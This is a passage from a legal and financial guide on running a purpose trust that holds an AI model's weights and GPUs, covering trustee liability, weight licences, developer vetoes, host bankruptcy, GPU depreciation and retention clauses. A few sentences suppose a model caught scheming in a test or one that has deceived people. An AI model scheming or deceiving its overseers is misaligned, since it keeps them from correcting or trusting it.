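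The trustee could decline the contract, ask the provider for a smaller commitment, or require the developer to give $1.8 million in cash alongside it. Alternatively, the developer could remain the customer and promise the trust a stated number of GPU-hours. In *Don King Productions v Warren* (1999), the English courts accepted that a party can hold the benefit of a contract on trust even where it may not assign the contract. But the developer would still control the account, and could delay the model's work or close the account. A trust meant to free the model from reliance on the developer would usually do better with cash.

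### When the trustee is personally bound

In most of these arrangements the trust is not a legal person, so the trustee signs the contracts. Traditionally, this made the trustee personally liable for the price, with a right to recover it from the trust fund. If the trustee owed a provider $500,000 and the fund had $200,000 left, the trustee had to pay the other $300,000 personally.

Section 1010 of the Uniform Trust Code reverses this for most contracts. Unless the contract provides otherwise, a trustee is not personally liable if they properly entered into it while administering the trust and disclosed that they were acting as trustee. The provider can still claim against the trust property, but in the example it would bear the $300,000 shortfall itself.

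States differ on how the trustee must make the disclosure. The West Virginia Code's *Limitation on personal liability of trustee* protects a trustee who disclosed the role "in the contract". The Vermont Statutes' section of the same name requires disclosure only "in making the contract", and treats the words "as trustee" after a signature as initial proof of disclosure. Disclosing the role in an email to the cloud provider's salesperson might therefore be enough in Vermont but not in West Virginia.

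A trustee who opens an online account risks becoming personally liable for it. Ticking a box leaves no signature to which the trustee can add "as trustee", and the account may well be in the trustee's own name and linked to their own credit card. The trustee should enter the trust's name in the customer field and get the provider to confirm in writing that it is dealing with a trustee. A personal guarantee would still leave the trustee liable, because section 1010 applies only where the contract doesn't provide otherwise.

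The protection covers only contracts that the trustee "properly" made. A trustee who had no power to buy the hardware, or who signed a far too large commitment, may not be protected. For torts and for obligations that come with owning property, the trustee is personally liable only if personally at fault. If a server's battery starts a fire, the trustee is personally liable if they ignored a recall notice, but not simply because they own the server.

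Under section 709 of the code, a trustee who personally pays proper expenses has a right to repayment from the trust. A trustee may also advance money to protect the property, for example by paying an overdue storage bill the day before the provider deletes the weights. The trustee then has a lien, or legal claim, on the trust property for that amount. The drafters expected such advances to be small and made in emergencies. Old GPUs and a file that might not sell would be poor security for a large advance.

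English trustees are more exposed because they are personally liable on a contract unless it limits the other party's claim to the trust's assets. Signing "as trustee" is not normally enough. Section 31 of the Trustee Act 2000 lets them recover properly incurred expenses, but only as far as the trust fund can cover them. Beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sometimes be made to pay the rest, but a purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so an English trustee should insist on a clause limiting liability to the trust fund.

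### Rights in the weights

A settlor that gives a trust "the model" may have given it a copy of the file, a licence to use the file, or only a promise that someone will keep storing it. Each protects the trust against different events.

A trustee who has a copy of the weights can keep the model from disappearing if the developer closes, but owning the disk does not settle what the trustee may do with the weights stored on it. Copyright may not protect weights, because an automated training process produces them and American copyright requires a human author. Developers rely heavily on trade secrecy and contract instead. English law has traditionally been reluctant to treat information as property. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirms that a digital thing can be property even if it fits neither of the traditional categories, but leaves courts to decide which things qualify.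 Weights are a weaker candidate than bitcoin because anyone with access to the file can duplicate it.

A licence to use the model is useless if the only copy is on a server the trustee can't reach. The licence should allow the trustee to run the model, make backups, move them between hosts and pass these rights to a successor. If the trust's purpose includes further training, the licence needs to cover that too. If the developer goes bankrupt and rejects the contract, US law generally lets a licensee of intellectual property, including trade secrets, keep its rights, but the developer would not have to go on hosting or maintaining the model. English law has no equivalent protection.

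Anthropic made the most prominent promise to store model weights in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*. It promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and every model it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The announcement came in 2025, on November 4 according to Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*. Anthropic also promised to interview models before retirement and keep a report with the weights.

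That promise is valuable, but it is a public commitment, not a contract with a trust, so a trustee would have difficulty enforcing it. It also might not cover a model that researchers caught scheming in a test and that the company never deployed. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz welcomes the commitment but objects that it ties the models' fate to the company's, and suggests lining up others to take over the task. A trust could do this if the developer agreed in advance to hand over the weights.

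A company may preserve a model without letting anyone use it. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) reports that the company retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026 but kept it available to paying users and, by request, to developers. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for every future model, explaining that the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. A trust whose purpose is to give a model time to think therefore needs an express right to run the model, as well as assurance that its file will survive.

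### Keeping weights usable

A trustee with its own copy of the weights has to guard against both theft and loss. A thief could run the model, which could be dangerous if it is misaligned or highly capable. Encryption reduces that risk, but anyone who loses the key can no longer use the file. One solution is to split the key into three parts, any two of which can open the file, and give one each to the trustee, the developer and an independent custodian. No single holder could then open the file, and the trust would still have access if one part were lost. The trustee now also needs to move keys to the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) gives a more immediate reason to move them, because it reports that each company had found mathematical weaknesses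 in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer US post-quantum standards.

Backups need a test restoration, in which an engineer copies the file to an empty machine and computes its checksum, a short code that changes if the data change. The engineer compares this with the checksum recorded at transfer, then starts the model and asks it a fixed set of questions. Different chips can round numbers slightly differently, so the answers may not match earlier ones word for word, but a large change would suggest that something is missing.

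A model may fail to run even if its weights are complete, because it also needs the program that loads them, the tokenizer (which converts text into the units the model processes) and suitable drivers and chips. It could also become hard to run if new hardware no longer supports the old software. The trustee should preserve these components with the weights and repeat the test after any major change. If the developer keeps the only copy, the trust should have a right to require the same test and receive the results.

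### The developer's veto

A developer may insist on approving any attempt to run the weights. It could have good reason, especially if the model has already deceived people, but it could also use the veto to avoid paying what it promised.

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws distinguishes a veto from a power to direct. A trustee must usually follow instructions from someone with a power to direct, unless they are plainly contrary to the trust or the trustee knows that following them would involve a serious breach of duty. When someone holds a veto, the trustee is still responsible for making the proposal. The comment compares the trustee's position to that of a co-trustee, who must act if the other co-trustee's refusal would cause a serious breach of trust. The trustee might therefore have to ask a court to overrule the developer. Some states have since replaced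 this part of the code with a later act on directed trusts, so the rules vary by state.

None of this helps much if the veto is in a software licence instead of the trust document, because the developer may then be exercising an ordinary contractual right. Ideally, both documents would limit the veto to stated safety grounds, set a deadline for a written answer, and name an independent person to settle disagreements. A developer might reasonably refuse to let an outsider decide whether a dangerous model can run, but the trustee should then at least have the right to require that the weights be preserved during the dispute.

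### If the provider fails

When a hosting company goes bankrupt, machines that belong to the trust do not become available to its creditors, but the trustee may be unable to collect them immediately. In the United States, an automatic stay restricts attempts to take property from the bankrupt company's premises, so the trustee may need the company's consent or the court's permission. Serial numbers and the operator's inventory then help show which machines the trust owns, which is particularly important if a lender claims every server in the building.

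The hosting agreement is separate from title. A company in bankruptcy can usually choose to keep or reject a contract that both sides still have to perform. If a bankrupt host rejects the hosting agreement, the trust still has its machines but nowhere to run them, and its claim for damages may recover very little. Core Scientific, a US data-centre operator, went bankrupt in December 2022 while hosting about 37,000 bitcoin-mining machines for Celsius, a crypto lender that was itself bankrupt. Celsius's ownership of the machines did not settle the companies' dispute over higher electricity costs, and in January 2023 Celsius agreed that Core could switch the machines off.

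Prepaid credits fare worse because they are normally a claim to future service, so if service stops, the trust becomes an unsecured creditor. A trust with $300,000 of unused credit would receive $30,000 if unsecured creditors recovered 10 cents on the dollar. It might do better if a buyer took over the business and honoured the credits, but the trustee can't count on that. Paying monthly means losing the discounts for prepayment, but it puts much less money at risk.

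When a company that stores data goes bankrupt, its customers may lose access to the data or control over who gets it. The genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, holding data on about 15 million customers. It kept operating, so customers could still download or delete their data during the case. That June the court approved a $305 million sale of the business, including the data, to a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki. The nonprofit promised to follow the existing privacy policies. 23andMe was not a hosting company, and its customers had agreed to terms that let it use their data. A contract for storing a model's weights should give the provider no right to use them, and should bar it from selling them to a buyer of the business.

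A good contract clause may be of little use if the hosting provider can no longer pay for electricity, because the servers could be off before a judge decides who may retrieve the file. The trustee therefore needs a second copy under a separate account with an unrelated provider, since two storage products from the same company would fail together. The second copy also needs a key that does not depend on the first.

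### Checklist for the first months

| Check | Loss it prevents |
|---|---|
| Before accepting office, read every contract that requires future payments | Taking on a cloud debt larger than the computing is worth |
| List all expiry, renewal and payment dates in the first week | Losing credits or a hosting place by missing a deadline |
| Match title documents to serial numbers in the racks | Paying to host machines that are missing or that the trust does not own |
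| Search for lenders' claims and obtain releases | Repossession for the developer's unpaid loan |
| Change passwords and put the trust's name in the operator's records | Erasure by a former user, or confusion with someone else's equipment |
| Confirm warranties, driver licences and insurance for the new owner | Paying for repairs or a fire that somebody else should have covered |
| Get export advice before a foreign transfer or move | Fines, seizure or machines that cannot legally leave |
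| Obtain the provider's written consent to any assignment | Paying for a cloud account that the trust has no right to use |
| Disclose the trustee's role in each contract and limit claims to the fund | The trustee's own savings going to a trust creditor |
| Secure both a copy of the weights and permission to run it | Having a file that the trustee may not use, or a licence with no file |
| Test a restoration and store the software with the weights | Discovering years later that the backup does not work |
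| Keep a second copy with an unrelated provider and buy credits in small amounts | Losing the model, or a large prepayment, in one bankruptcy |

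## Measuring how fast compute loses value

Once the trustee controls the hardware, they need to know what it is worth now and roughly what it will be worth in a few years. Otherwise they can't tell whether a GPU rented to strangers belongs in the reserve fund, or what the model's own computing costs the trust. Estimates of how long a GPU lasts range from one year to more than ten, partly because people use "lasts" to mean different things.

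### Failure, obsolescence and depreciation

Nobody has published an authoritative figure for how long a data-centre GPU runs before it physically fails, according to IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026), a survey of the second-hand market. Nvidia's data sheet for the A100, its leading AI chip of 2020, gives neither a failure rate nor an expected service life.

Obsolescence lowers what customers will pay for a chip that still works. Nvidia launched the T4, a small data-centre GPU, in 2018, and IntuitionLabs cites a trade report that it still rents for about $0.15 an hour. At that rate, a T4 rented for every hour of the year would bring in roughly $1,300 before electricity costs.

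Accounting depreciation is the part of an asset's cost that a company charges against its profit each year, on a schedule it chooses in advance. Economic depreciation is the fall in what the owner could get by selling the asset or renting it out. A trustee deciding what a server is worth needs the economic figure, which can differ from the accounting one in direction as well as size. In 2026, rents for several old GPUs rose while their owners kept depreciating them in their accounts.

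### Two formulas applied to one server

Hashrate Index's *Announcement* of a hardware price index lists a median asking price of $324,438 for a new server with eight H100s, the Nvidia chip that followed the A100. We can round this to $320,000 and assume that the trust could resell the server for $25,000 after five years.

Straight-line depreciation spreads the loss evenly. If C is the cost, S the expected resale value and N the number of years:

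annual depreciation = (C − S) / N

For this server, that is ($320,000 − $25,000) / 5, or $59,000 a year.

Declining-balance depreciation takes the same percentage each year of whatever value is left. With a yearly rate d, the value after t years is:

value = C × (1 − d)^t

The rate that takes the server from C to S in N years is:

d = 1 − (S / C)^(1/N)

Here d is 1 − (25,000 / 320,000)^(1/5), or about 40%, the same yearly loss assumed earlier for the GPUs in the $10 million fund.

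| End of year | Straight-line value | Declining-balance value at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $261,000 | $192,000 |
| 2 | $202,000 | $115,200 |
| 3 | $143,000 | $69,120 |
| 4 | $84,000 | $41,472 |
| 5 | $25,000 | $24,883 |

The two schedules start and end at the same values but differ by $86,800 after two years. If the trustee has reported the straight-line value to the enforcer and then has to sell at the lower one, the trust will seem to have lost $86,800 in a day, although most of that loss happened in the first year.

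Declining balance is the more natural guess for equipment that faces a new competitor every year or so. But both formulas depend on an estimated resale value, which may turn out to be wrong. Hashrate Index found a median asking price of $246,000 for a refurbished H100 server, 76% of the price of a new one, though sellers may get less. The 40% schedule falls to that level in about six months and the straight-line schedule in about fifteen. Many refurbished H100 servers are probably older than fifteen months, since the chip came out in 2022.

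### The useful lives that large operators use

In accounting, an asset's useful life is the period over which a company writes it off. IntuitionLabs quotes the useful-life estimates for servers and networking equipment in the big cloud companies' annual reports. Microsoft lengthened its estimate from four years to six, and Alphabet also uses six. Meta moved to 5.5 years for most of its equipment in 2025. Amazon went from five years to six in January 2024, then back to five for part of its fleet in January 2025. Amazon also retired some equipment early, though its report doesn't establish that this included GPUs.

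Among neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, CoreWeave depreciates its GPUs over six years, Lambda over five and Nebius over four, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025).

These choices greatly affect reported profit. Meta's longer estimate reduced its depreciation expense for the year by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion, although the servers were the same. Changing the $320,000 server's estimated life from five years to six would cut the annual charge from $59,000 to about $49,200 without raising the price a buyer would offer.

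A trustee shouldn't simply adopt one of these figures, because they cover ordinary servers and network switches as well as GPUs, and a cloud company has more ways to use an aging GPU than a trust does. SiliconANGLE describes a chip that is used to train new models for two years, answer users' requests for the next two, and run non-urgent batch jobs for the last two. An operator with thousands of customers can move a GPU to less demanding work in this way, but a trust with one server and one model may have no such work for it. SiliconANGLE expects the large companies to settle on about five years, and discloses that many of the firms it discusses are its sponsors or clients.

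### The argument that five or six years is too long

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the large cloud companies of understating their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to the Tom's Hardware article *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, he argued that they were stretching the useful lives of their hardware to five or six years while Nvidia released a new chip design roughly every year. In 2024 an unnamed Google architect had put the service life of a data-centre GPU at one to three years.

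Nvidia replied to such critics that old chips find new buyers, but Princeton CITP doubted there would be enough buyers. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-centre equipment a year, and the businesses that buy older chips had not grown at anything like that pace. If each generation reached the second-hand market before buyers had absorbed the previous one, prices would drop sharply.

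The Princeton note also makes an argument about electricity, which seems stronger because it doesn't depend on counting buyers. Newer chips do more work per watt, and many data centres can't get more power. Suppose an H100 server uses 10 kilowatts and earns $150,000 a year after running costs. If a newer server would earn $250,000 a year from the same 10 kilowatts, after both running costs and its purchase price, the operator does better to scrap the H100 server, even if it has years of working life left and still easily covers its own electricity bill.

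Finally, the note proposed using rental prices to test whether demand for old chips was healthy, and prices in December 2025 suggested it was not. An H100 cost $2.10 an hour, down from a peak of more than $8, and an A100 cost $1.35. Princeton CITP concluded that renters were paying little more than the cost of keeping the machines on, which was probably an exaggeration. At the hosting price assumed earlier, $24,000 a year for an eight-GPU server, power and space cost about 34 cents per GPU-hour. Repairs, networking and staff would have to cost several times as much to bring the total near $2.

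### Rents in 2026

The rent on a one-year H100 contract then rose 38%, from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years before. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand from AI coding tools, image and video generation, and newly funded AI companies, and to supply problems. Memory prices had multiplied, server makers had raised their own prices by more than the extra cost, and some operators had delayed or abandoned new clusters.

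The 38% increase in rent raised owners' net income by a larger percentage. If a GPU costs $0.70 an hour to host and maintain, an increase in rent from $1.70 to $2.35 raises the owner's net income from $1.00 to $1.65 an hour, or by 65%. A fall in rent would likewise reduce net income by a larger percentage than the rent itself fell.

The rise continued unevenly. In September, the Korean journalist 정 reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026) that the H100 price on Ornn, a compute trading platform, had risen about 22% in a month. EconoTimes published two later readings, in *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* page includes a price history for the earlier years. The rows below do not form one continuous series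 because the publishers measure different things.

| Date | H100 price per GPU-hour | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) |
| September 7, 2026 | $3.28 | Hourly cloud rental on Ornn (정) |
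| October 16, 2026 | $2.74 | Completed rentals from neoclouds (EconoTimes) |
| November 28, 2026 | $2.95 | "Implied" rental price (EconoTimes) |

Even older chips found customers. In August, CoreWeave disclosed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip came out. Its chief executive, Mike Intrator, said that pricing for earlier generations was "at or above where it was years ago", according to Tom's Hardware. Intrator has an incentive to say this because CoreWeave sells this capacity and depreciates the hardware over six years. Still, a signed contract is better evidence than an opinion about useful lives.

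Prices for newer chips rose much faster. The venture capitalist Tunguz reported that Ornn's price for the B200, from the Blackwell generation that succeeded the H100, rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. By September it was $6.75. In late November it was $9.07, down 8.8% from a peak on November 8, according to a news-agency report that SpaceX资讯 reposted on a Chinese share-trading forum as *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (2026).

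The same report gives other signs that the market is weakening. SpaceX, which rents out computing capacity, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic chose not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an improved version of the H100, and SpaceX began offering them for early 2027 at about $5, about 23% below the going rate. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. Contract prices for the B300 and GB300, the top Blackwell products, fell 10% in November. For most contract lengths this was the first monthly fall on record, according to SemiAnalysis data in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). The H100's implied price did not fall immediately, and rose 2.1% in the week to November 28.

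### Why published prices disagree

In mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, which is 29% higher. For an eight-GPU server rented all year, the difference is about $55,000. Both figures were accurate, but they measured different things. EconoTimes explains that the index used actual neocloud rentals and gave more weight to larger volumes. The median covered 36 advertised rates from 34 providers, all for on-demand use, which the customer can stop at any time.

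Advertised rates change slowly. According to SemiAnalysis, a provider typically holds its on-demand price fixed while the share of its machines in use varies, then reprices when nearly all of them are rented or half are idle. Customers who rent in bulk also negotiate their rates. Until its November price cut, SpaceX charged small customers more than large ones for Blackwell chips.

Contract length makes an even bigger difference. *Adding It Up* (2026), from the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, found that contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million a year per megawatt of data-centre capacity, while five-year contracts brought in $9.7 million to $18.7 million. Some of that gap may exist because operators signed the long contracts before rents rose.

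Publishers also collect prices differently. For its one-year index, SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and reports the range of the middle half of their answers. Its composite index mixes survey answers with posted prices and gives the big cloud companies extra weight. The composite was $2.80 in both November 2025 and March 2026, so a trustee who followed it would have missed the whole jump in one-year contract prices.

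Even figures based on transactions can conflict. The October index had risen 4.6% in 30 days, so it must have been near $2.62 in mid-September, about a week after Ornn's reading of $3.28. Ornn's price had swung between the mid-$2 range and more than $3 within a month, which may explain some of the difference. Prices also differ in what they include. When the metals-price publisher SMM (2026) launched an index for China, it specified that the price covered a whole server of eight H100s, electricity for the GPUs, and tax. A quote that leaves out power or storage understates the full cost.

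CF Benchmarks (2026), which launched its own H100 index in July, concedes that no single reference price is widely established. A trustee should therefore be somewhat skeptical of any one figure, including figures from firms that sell price data.

### Choosing a figure for a valuation

The right figure depends on what the trustee would do with the asset. The best evidence of a server's resale value is a dealer's written offer for that machine, minus the cost of removing and shipping it. Rental indices don't measure resale value, and asking prices for used GPUs vary widely. IntuitionLabs found one seller asking $4,500 for a 40-gigabyte A100, a forum commenter who put used cards at $2,000 to $4,000, and refurbished cards at around $7,800.

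A complete server is also worth more than its chips sold separately. Some versions of these GPUs fit only a special circuit board, so few private buyers can use one alone. In December 2025, a seller asked $18,000 each for three unused H100s of this kind, while the refurbished servers in Hashrate Index work out to $30,750 per GPU. Resold hardware may also lose its warranty, since two dealers that IntuitionLabs examined do not let buyers transfer it.

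For a GPU that the trust rents to strangers, the trustee should use the prices paid in completed rentals of the same chip, for the contract length the trust would offer. The trustee must then allow for hours when nobody rents the GPU. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, an eight-GPU server brings in about $192,000 a year before costs if it is always rented, and about $134,000 if it is rented 70% of the time.

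The advertised price is more useful for valuing the model's own computing. A trust that needs a few hundred GPU-hours a month has little power to negotiate, so it will probably pay the posted rate. At $3.53 an hour, renting 7,000 hours a year costs $24,710, which is the figure to compare with the cost of owning a machine. Using the transaction index would understate the trust's rental cost by $5,530.

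Each valuation should record the chip, the date, the contract length and the source. Rents can change fast, and the record will show what the trustee knew at the time. In October 2025, for example, a trustee could reasonably have expected H100 rents to keep falling. If that turned out to be wrong, the record would show that the forecast was common and not careless.

### Durable chips or a temporary shortage

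Some people conclude from 2026 that GPUs stay useful for far longer than Burry and others supposed. Others conclude that a shortage of new chips has kept customers on old ones, and that prices for old chips will fall once supply catches up.

Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026) makes the best case that chips hold their value, arguing that freely downloadable models let operators use old chips profitably. On one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an A100 running at full capacity produced a million tokens (the word fragments that models write) for $0.12 in rent, against $0.27 on an H100. The two measurements used different software setups, so the exact ratio is doubtful. From March to September, the share of listed A100s being rented rose from 74% to 90%, even though providers listed 13% more of them. Ornn notes that it hasn't shown that freely downloadable models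 caused the rise.

Ornn also estimates prices for contracts of different lengths, which imply a forecast of economic depreciation. If the one-month H100 price is 100, a three-year contract costs 68.2 a month and a five-year contract costs 59.8. The five-year customer pays 60 × 59.8 = 3,588 in total, and the three-year customer pays 36 × 68.2 = 2,455. The difference of 1,133 is the price of the last 24 months, or about 47 a month. So the H100's implied rent in years four and five is 47% of the current one-month price. The figure is 74% for the A100 and 31% for the B200.

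Ornn reads the A100's figure as a sign of a long earning life. It could equally mean that the A100 had already lost most of its value and had less left to lose. The marks are analysts' estimates, and nobody is obliged to trade at them. Providers also accept lower rents in exchange for a longer commitment anyway. But in April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some buyers were paying more than the on-demand rate for longer contracts, to be sure of supply.

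That kind of buying points to a shortage, and so do relative prices. An H100 rented for about half as much as a B200 on Ornn in September, and for less than a third as much in the late-November figures from EconoTimes. The publishers may not measure quite the same thing, but the change is large. The H100 kept losing value relative to the B200, much as the critics had predicted, but a general rise in rents hid this decline, and H100 owners did well in dollar terms in 2026.

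The evidence seems to partly support both readings. A chip that still earns rent after six years, with a contract into its ninth, is hard to reconcile with a service life of one to three years. Princeton CITP also proposed rents as its test, and rents have since moved against its position. But its warning about a glut is still untested because there was no glut in 2026, and Burry's sum covers the years to 2028. Scarcity seems to explain most of the 2026 increase in rents.

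Rents in 2027 may show whether the durability reading or the shortage reading is right. According to 凤凰网, one Nvidia programme is bringing more than 600 megawatts online with partner companies, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts, and new US export rules have put about 300 megawatts that foreign customers used to rent back on the market. If H100s and A100s stay almost fully rented at well above their running costs after that capacity arrives, the durability reading will look right. A drop in their rents towards running costs would support the shortage reading, as would operators switching off working chips to free up power. Prices from completed sales of used servers, sorted by age, would help more than further argument about useful lives, but nobody seems to publish them.

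Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX both rents out chips and wants to rent more, said in December that rents were still rising for large, well-networked clusters but falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs without fast connections. A trust with one or two servers would be in the weaker part of that market, so headlines about scarce GPUs may not apply to it.

Until there is better evidence, a cautious trustee would value a rental GPU at both today's rent of $2.74 an hour and the October 2025 rent of $1.70. After running costs of $0.70 an hour, the owner earns $2.04 at the higher rent and $1.00 at the lower. If the investment makes sense only at the higher rent, the trustee is betting that the shortage will last. The lower rent is also safer for planning how much the trust must save towards a replacement, provided the trustee doesn't also assume that the replacement will be cheap.

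### Unused hours and expiring credits

A trust loses its unused GPU-hours completely, whatever happens to chip prices. If an eight-GPU server stands idle for 40% of the year, the trust loses 28,032 of its 70,080 GPU-hours. At $1.70 per GPU-hour, that is about $48,000 of missed rent, and at $2.35 it rises to about $66,000, before subtracting the electricity saved. A higher resale price would not offset this loss, because the trust would have had that gain even if it had used the machine.

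Cloud credits need their own valuation method because neither depreciation formula fits them. A credit that the trust can't resell is worth no more than the remaining balance or what the model will spend before the credit expires, whichever is smaller. Suppose the trust has $90,000 of credit that expires in six months, and the model uses $10,000 a month. The credit is worth at most $60,000. If the model then uses nothing for a month, the balance is still $90,000, but the credit is now worth at most $50,000. An account statement would not show the loss until the credit expires, when the unused $40,000 would disappear.

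Rising prices also hurt a trust whose credit is in dollars. At $1.70 an hour, $100,000 buys about 58,800 GPU-hours, and at $2.35 it buys about 42,600. A contract for a fixed number of GPU-hours avoids that problem, though those hours expire too. The trustee should compare the remaining balance with the model's recent use every month, so that there is time to bring work forward before the balance expires.

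## Deciding whether to keep, sell or diversify

Suppose a trustee receives $4 million of GPUs and $1 million of bonds. If GPU prices halve, the trust falls to $3 million, a 40% loss. Few professional trustees would accept that much exposure to one company's shares, which, unlike GPUs, don't lose value just by getting older.

These GPUs are inception assets, meaning property that the trustee received from the settlor rather than bought. To decide whether to keep them, the trustee first reads the trust's terms, which can change the ordinary rules. If the terms leave the question open, the trustee must diversify unless an exception applies. The trustee then records the reasons for the decision and sets a date to review it.

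### Clauses that permit the trustee to keep an asset

Section 1(b) of UPIA makes the prudent investor rule a default, and Ohio's version adds that a trust document can alter the rule without mentioning the act. But in *Wood v. U.S. Bank, N.A.* (2005), in an opinion by Judge Painter, an Ohio appeal court held that not just any clause about keeping assets is enough to alter it.

John Wood, a Cincinnati lawyer, left a trust worth over $8 million, about four fifths of it in shares of Firstar, the bank that became trustee. The trust document let the trustee keep any securities it received, including the bank's own shares. The estate owed nearly $4 million in taxes and other debts. To help pay them, the bank sold about half of the trust's other main shareholding but only a tenth of the Firstar shares, which left the trust even less diversified. Firstar's share price rose from about $21 to almost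 $35, and Wood's widow asked the bank to sell some. The bank did not, and by mid-2000 the price had fallen to $16. Her expert estimated her loss at $771,099.

A jury found for the bank, but Painter ordered a new trial because the trial judge had asked the jury only whether the bank had abused its discretion. In his view, the clause lifted the usual ban on a trustee holding its own shares but left the duty to diversify in place. To remove that duty, a trust needs specific language that authorises or directs the trustee to keep more in one investment than would normally be prudent. He also rejected an Oklahoma decision that the duty covers only investments the trustee buys. Under the Oklahoma rule, a trustee could keep every GPU that a developer handed over without considering whether the trust held too many.

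The Indiana Court of Appeals reached the opposite result in *Americans for the Arts v. Ruth Lilly Charitable Remainder Annuity Trust* (2006) because the clause was different. In January 2002, two trusts created for Ruth Lilly, an heir to the Eli Lilly drug fortune, received $285 million of the company's shares. The bank finished diversifying that October, after the share price had dropped. According to the Indianapolis Business Journal, the charities that were to receive most of the remaining money blamed the delay for a $102 million decline. But under the trust document, any investment the bank kept in good faith was proper "despite any resulting risk or lack of diversification". Judge Baker accepted that a trust can modify the duty to diversify by permitting the trustee to keep some or all of its assets, and the charities lost. Their lawyers had also reviewed the documents before the trusts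 began and had not objected to the clause.

The two cases can be hard to tell apart. In *Fifth Third Bank v. Firstar Bank* (2006), a clause let the trustee keep original property "without liability for loss or depreciation", even if it made up a disproportionate part of the trust, but the Ohio court found no clear intention to remove the duty to diversify. A developer that wants its trustee to keep GPUs should therefore name the machines, state how much of the fund they may represent, and say explicitly that the duty does not apply to them while they run the model.

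A trustee who is allowed to keep an asset is not obliged to keep it. John D. Rockefeller Jr. created a trust for his granddaughter Lucy Waletzky in 1943, funded it mostly with shares in two oil companies, and gave the trustee absolute discretion to keep them. The bank began selling them in 1967. Waletzky later claimed that she would have had another $58 million if the bank had kept the shares for the whole 50 years covered by the accounts. Surrogate Mella dismissed the claim in *Matter of JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A.* (2025). The trust document authorised the bank to keep the shares but did not require it to, and the shares' later performance didn't make the sales imprudent. By the same reasoning, a trustee with a broad retention clause can still sell GPUs, even if a shortage then drives up their price.

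### Clauses that require the trustee to keep an asset

A settlor can go further and forbid a sale. Charles Dumont's will, which funded a trust with Kodak shares in 1958, barred the trustee, a bank, from selling them to diversify and allowed a sale only for some other "compelling reason". Kodak's price fell sharply in the 1970s, but the bank treated the clause as a virtual order to keep the shares and did not start reducing the holding significantly until late 2001. According to the trial court's 2004 decision, published by the New York State Unified Court System, bank officers received a legal analysis of the clause shortly before the litigation began but did not pursue the matter.

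Dorsey & Whitney's *New York Appellate Court Reverses $24 Million* (2006) reports that the trial court awarded $24 million against the bank and an appeal court reversed the award. The bank eventually won, but the clause did not keep it out of years of litigation. Nobody had defined a "compelling reason", and the bank had not sought an early legal opinion on what the words meant.

A similar clause would do more harm to a trust that holds GPUs. Kodak's stock could recover, and its price did rise again in the 1980s, but a GPU that falls behind newer chips will probably stay behind. A trustee required to keep GPUs for twenty years would end up paying to store nearly worthless hardware. Section 412 of the Uniform Trust Code lets a court change a trust's terms because of circumstances the settlor did not anticipate, but a developer could hardly claim that it had not expected chips to become obsolete.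 A better clause would require the trustee to keep the weights, but to keep hardware only while the model uses it. It should also list the events that permit a sale, such as a failed server, the loss of a hosting site, or a written finding that renting would be cheaper.

### Putting the hardware inside a company

The British Virgin Islands has a statute for settlors who want trustees to keep a company and not interfere in its management. Under the *Virgin Islands Special Trusts Act* (2003), known as VISTA, the trustee holds designated shares "on trust to retain them", and this duty takes priority over preserving or increasing the value of the trust. The trustee is not accountable for losses from keeping the shares, including losses caused by the directors' imprudence, and has no general duty of care over what the company owns.

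VISTA covers only shares in certain British Virgin Islands companies. It would not protect a trustee who owned GPUs directly, so a developer would first have to put the hardware into such a company and then give the trust the shares. At least one trustee must hold a local trust licence or be a prescribed kind of private trust company. Mourant's *BVI*, a law firm's guide, describes VISTA purpose trusts that already hold shares in special-purpose finance companies, so a company that exists only to run a model would not need a new legal structure.

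VISTA moves the hardware decisions from the trustee to the company's directors. Withers' *Guiding you through VISTA trusts* explains that the business can continue for as long as the directors think fit. They owe duties to the company but none under the trust. The trustee, who cannot be a director, must normally stay out of the company's affairs. The trustee might have no duty to act even after learning that the directors had stopped running the model and rented out every GPU.

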